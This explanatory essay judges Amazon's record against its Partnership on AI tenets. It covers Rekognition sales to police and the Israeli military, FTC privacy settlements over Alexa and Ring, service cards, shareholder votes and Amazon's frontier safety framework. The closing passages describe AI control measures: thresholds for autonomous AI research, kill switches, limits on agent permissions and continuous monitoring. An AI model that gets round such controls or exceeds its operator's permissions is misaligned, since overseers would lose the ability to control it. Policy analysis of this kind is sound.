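The one direct allegation that Amazon broke the moratorium comes from Charles Forrest, a former employee, who claimed in a British case that it had sold Rekognition's face recognition to UK police. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon says it has kept its word worldwide. According to the OECD's *Amazon Accused of Violating Sanctions by Selling Facial Recognition Tech to Russia* (2024), Forrest also accused Amazon of supplying a Russian company, VisionLabs, through a Dutch shell company, and Amazon denies this too. These are one former employee's claims, and they shouldn't count against Amazon unless a court or documents confirm them.

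In April 2026 Amazon closed Rekognition's streaming video feature to new customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Live tracking through cameras was one of the uses that had alarmed the coalition in 2018. But customers who had used the feature recently can keep using it, and AWS directs others to ways of analysing video frame by frame. The notice does not mention any concern about rights.

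The most serious recent reports are about an army, which the moratorium doesn't cover. The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers* (2025) cites internal documents showing that Israel's defence ministry bought access to Rekognition, partly for an intelligence project of the military command responsible for the West Bank. Amazon declined to comment. In November 2026 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the Gaza war for a face recognition project. The army reportedly used Rekognition to look for hostages as well as suspected militants, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*.

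AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. Privacy is a fair reason not to inspect customers' data, but the reply left out that the army unit had reportedly told Amazon about the upload and its purpose in early 2024. Whether this use violated human rights depends on facts that are not public, such as what soldiers did with the matches. Amazon also wouldn't tell The Intercept whether it had assessed the human rights impact of its sales to Israeli weapons companies, although it describes such assessments as part of its practice in its published principles. Amazon suspended police departments as a class without looking at their searches, and it could limit armies in the same way.

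## Testing the promises on privacy, explanation, accountability and safety

Police face recognition is a small part of Amazon's AI business. The company's consumer devices, language models, and dealings with shareholders and staff provide the evidence on whether it kept its promises to protect privacy, explain its AI systems, be accountable and keep the technology reliable.

### Privacy

In the sixth tenet, PAI's members promise to work to protect people's privacy and security. On 31 May 2023 Amazon agreed to settle two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, over products people keep in their homes.

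The first was about Alexa, which saves a recording of each spoken request and transcribes it. According to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the government alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default since at least May 2018. US law lets companies keep such recordings only as long as they reasonably need them. Amazon had also assured users that they could delete recordings and location data, but sometimes failed to delete everything. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said Amazon had kept the children's data to refine its voice recognition, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine* (2023).

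Amazon paid a $25 million penalty. The court order requires it to honour deletion requests and to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. The FTC said the order would also stop Amazon from training its algorithms on the data it had to delete.

The second case concerned Ring, Amazon's home camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring had let any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had also used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Its weak defences against password guessing let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers, and some hackers used the cameras to shout racist slurs at children. Ring had to pay $5.8 million, set up a security programme, and delete videos and face data from before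 2018 along with anything it had built from them. The FTC later sent refunds to 117,044 customers, about $48 each.

Amazon said it disagreed with the FTC's claims in both cases and denied breaking the law. It has a partial defence on Ring because many of the alleged violations came before it bought the company in February 2018. However, the FTC said Ring did not introduce measures such as multi-factor authentication until 2019, despite warnings from its own employees and outside researchers, so Amazon owned Ring for part of that delay.

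The Alexa case is stronger evidence. No court tested the allegations, and the incomplete deletions may have been technical faults. But the government also said that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, which would be a design choice. If that account is correct, Amazon contradicted its privacy promise.

The deletion of old child profiles and Ring's security programme followed legal orders, so neither is evidence that Amazon acted because of a principle. Amazon made some smaller changes at Ring without a legal order. Senator Edward Markey (2025) credited it with telling users more clearly that they could refuse to share footage with police, and with no longer forwarding users' posts about incidents to police unprompted. Both changes came after he opened an inquiry.

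Markey's letter was mainly about Familiar Faces, a newer feature that Amazon announced in September 2025 and planned to start releasing that December. It lets a Ring doorbell identify friends, relatives and neighbours who often appear on camera. Owners have to switch it on, but Markey objected that this protects only the owner, because a courier or passer-by gets no notice and no chance to refuse.

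Markey is right about consent, since Ring's software can't tell a neighbour from a stranger without analysing both faces. The harm depends on how long Ring keeps the strangers' data and who can obtain it, and he asked Amazon about both. He also complained that Amazon had declined to answer when he asked in 2019 whether it planned to add face recognition to Ring.

In October 2025 Ring announced a partnership with Flock, which runs a network of AI-powered cameras. In a proposal filed with Amazon, IPJC's *Alignment Report*, some shareholders objected that ICE had used Flock's data in immigration enforcement. The partnership has since ended.

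Amazon makes firmer promises to businesses. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which gives its answers to a questionnaire that the OECD publishes, the company says that Bedrock, its service for running AI models, does not store or review customers' prompts. It also says that AWS does not use those prompts to train the models it offers there.

### Explanation

The seventh tenet states a belief that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate. Amazon's main contribution is the AI Service Card, a document that explains the uses, limits and design of one of its cloud AI services and how to get good results from it. Amazon launched the cards in 2022, a year before it joined voluntary White House commitments that included reporting publicly on what its models can and cannot do. It was therefore publishing this kind of document before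 the White House asked for it, though cautious business customers may well have wanted it too.

According to Amazon's documentation for Nova, its own family of models, the system filters each prompt, may add material from a customer's database, and filters the model's answer before returning it. Amazon says it trains the model on a large body of data, adjusts it using examples and human feedback, and tunes the filters. A developer whose harmless request fails can at least work out that a filter may have blocked it. The documents don't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which is a harder problem and closer to what "interpret" usually means.

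Amazon's disclosures are less detailed on training data. The company says it used "curated data from a variety of sources", including licensed, proprietary, open source and publicly available data, which covers almost anything a company could have used. The OECD asked companies in its questionnaire whether they disclose the sources of their data, including how they obtain data labelling. Amazon answered yes and, in a single sentence, referred readers to its service cards and technical documents. It did not mention PAI's recommendations on how to treat the people who label the data.

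Amazon has done more on marking AI-generated media. Its Nova models for images, video and speech add watermarks that people can't easily see or hear, and Amazon provides tools to detect them. It also attaches a record of origin to images from some of its models, and in September 2024 it joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets the technical standard for such records. The missing case study for PAI's Synthetic Media Framework looks a little less damning because Amazon was working on the same problem through another organisation.

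The cards are for developers who build on AWS, and Amazon's answers to the OECD focus on Nova, so they are of little use to a parent with an Echo speaker or somebody walking past a Ring doorbell. In October 2025, Markey asked whether Amazon tested Ring's face recognition on different demographic groups and published the results. Amazon also writes the documents itself and chooses which limitations to include.

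Amazon therefore *partly kept* this promise. The service cards disclose real information that Amazon could have withheld, and they would have been useful in 2018, when its advice to police on Rekognition's confidence threshold kept changing. But they explain Amazon's AI mostly to customers who build with it.

### Accountability

Under the fourth tenet, AI developers must engage with a broad range of stakeholders and be accountable to them. Shareholders can formally ask for this by putting proposals to a vote at the annual meeting.

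In 2025 some Amazon shareholders asked the company's board to commission and publish an independent assessment of how well it oversaw the human rights risks of AI. They cited a hiring tool that Amazon had reportedly scrapped in 2018 because it had learned to prefer male candidates. They also cited a reported contract to analyse military drone footage, which Google had dropped after its employees protested. The proposal won 10.27% of the vote, according to *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, a page in the Principles for Responsible Investment's database of shareholder votes.

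The request was mild, because the assessment could have left out confidential information and would not have stopped any sales. Still, the board can fairly point out that most of the company's investors didn't want it. The vote doesn't settle whether Amazon is accountable to the other people the tenet covers, since someone wrongly identified by a face search probably can't vote at the annual meeting.

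For 2026, shareholders proposed a public report on whether Amazon's AI sales were consistent with its own eight priorities for responsible AI. This time there was no vote, and PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists the proposal as "Omitted".

The proposal's proponents said that Israel had used Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract, in its attacks on Palestinians, and that AWS had stored military and surveillance data and in some cases aided airstrikes. They also said that AWS hosted many of the databases the US Department of Homeland Security uses to track and deport immigrants, and would host a new system for identifying people. They relied on press investigations and campaign groups' reports, and acknowledged that the Israeli contract was not public.

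The most important allegation for judging the tenets is about AWS's contract with Israel. Citing an October 2025 investigation, the proponents said the contract forbids AWS to suspend or restrict the service even if Israel breaks AWS's terms. If this is true, Amazon gave up the power it used in 2020 to suspend police use of Rekognition, and would have little way to act on its promise to oppose AI that violates human rights, at least with this customer.

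Amazon left out other new shareholder proposals too. Several investor groups, including Oxfam America and SOC Investment Group, campaigned against re-electing four directors at the meeting on 20 May 2026 because the company had decided "to unilaterally exclude new shareholder proposals", according to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*. US rules allow companies to leave out some proposals, so the decision was not necessarily improper. But shareholders had less say than in 2019, when Amazon failed to keep the two Rekognition proposals off the ballot.

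More than 1,000 Amazon employees have also signed the *AI Open Letter*, published by the group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and addressed to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and his senior team. They criticise an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development" and argue that Amazon is abandoning its climate goals to build data centres, pushing staff to produce more in less time, and helping to build a surveillance state. According to the letter, Amazon's annual emissions have grown by roughly 35% since 2019, despite a promise to reach net zero by 2040. The signatories are a small share of Amazon's workforce, but some of them build the systems they criticise.

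In its answers to the OECD, Amazon says its data centres use 15% more energy than their computers alone need, against an industry average of 25%, and that new cooling equipment reduces the energy used for cooling. This doesn't rebut the employees' climate complaint, because a company can run each data centre more efficiently and still emit more in total by building many more of them.

Amazon has a better record of funding outside research. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded a $20 million, three-year programme on fairness in AI, which supported 70 academics at more than 40 institutions and led to 283 publications. The programme is good evidence that Amazon kept to the third tenet, on open research into the ethics of AI, but weaker evidence of accountability, because academics can publish on fairness in general without access to Amazon's products or customers.

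On its sales to governments, Amazon *contradicted* its stated belief in accountability. It did not answer basic questions from Congress about Rekognition, and shareholders who asked for a report on similar matters in 2026 did not get a vote on their request. Amazon has been more open about its models.

### Safety

In the sixth tenet, the Partnership's members also promise to work towards robust, reliable and trustworthy AI that operates within secure limits. Amazon has set such limits for its most capable models in its Frontier Model Safety Framework.

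The framework covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and AI that can do AI research by itself. For each, Amazon defines a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need extra safeguards. It tests models during training, before release and again before any update that could make them much more capable. The tests include automated benchmarks, attacks by specialists who try to get harmful answers, and uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Amazon says it will add safeguards before deploying any model that reaches a threshold.

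Amazon has let outsiders do some of its safety checks. For its Nova Premier model, Nemesys Insights assessed the weapons risks and METR, an independent evaluator, assessed the model's ability to automate AI research. Amazon published its evaluation of the model. It has also committed $5 million in computing credits to a US government consortium on AI safety and £5 million to a research project on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) led by the UK's AI Security Institute.

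This is substantial work, but Amazon sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Amazon also didn't answer yes or no when the OECD asked in a questionnaire whether it reports incidents publicly. It said that it takes "a structured approach" that balances transparency against security.

The framework is also limited to catastrophic risks. None of its three thresholds would have applied to a doorbell with weak password protection or a children's product that never deleted its recordings, the failures Amazon has had to pay for. Testing Nova is the best part of Amazon's safety record, but the tenet covers ordinary products as well as frontier models, so Amazon *partly kept* its promise on safety.

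In September 2026 the debate moved from testing to the pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him (李, 2026, *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论*). The chief executives of Nvidia and Meta disagreed, arguing that each company should assess and control its own risks.

Amazon took a position five days after Amodei did. According to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), a spokesperson said, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety." The company said developers should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but it did not back a slowdown. It also warned of risks if the industry did not act collectively and said it expected companies to work with governments on protections, which went further than what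 Nvidia and Meta had said.

The statement added little to what Amazon's framework already required. It also left out a danger that worries supporters of a slowdown, because testing before release doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while a laboratory is still using it internally.

Amazon had money at stake whether it supported or opposed a slowdown. By LI's account, it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might add up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon also holds a stake in OpenAI, according to IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026). A slowdown could reduce both companies' demand for Amazon's computing. But they were two of its most important partners and were asking for a slowdown, so opposing it outright would have been awkward.

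Matt Garman, the head of AWS, set out a fuller position in a November blog post, which Bensinger (2026) covered in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*. "Trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions," Garman wrote. He argued that companies should engineer AI systems so that the outcome stays under control whatever the model does, and should treat a kill switch as a last resort, like a car's emergency brake. He said an AI agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer, and that developers should stress-test their controls and monitor models continuously. The permissions rule is more useful than anything in the September statement because a customer can check whether an agent has more access than its operator.
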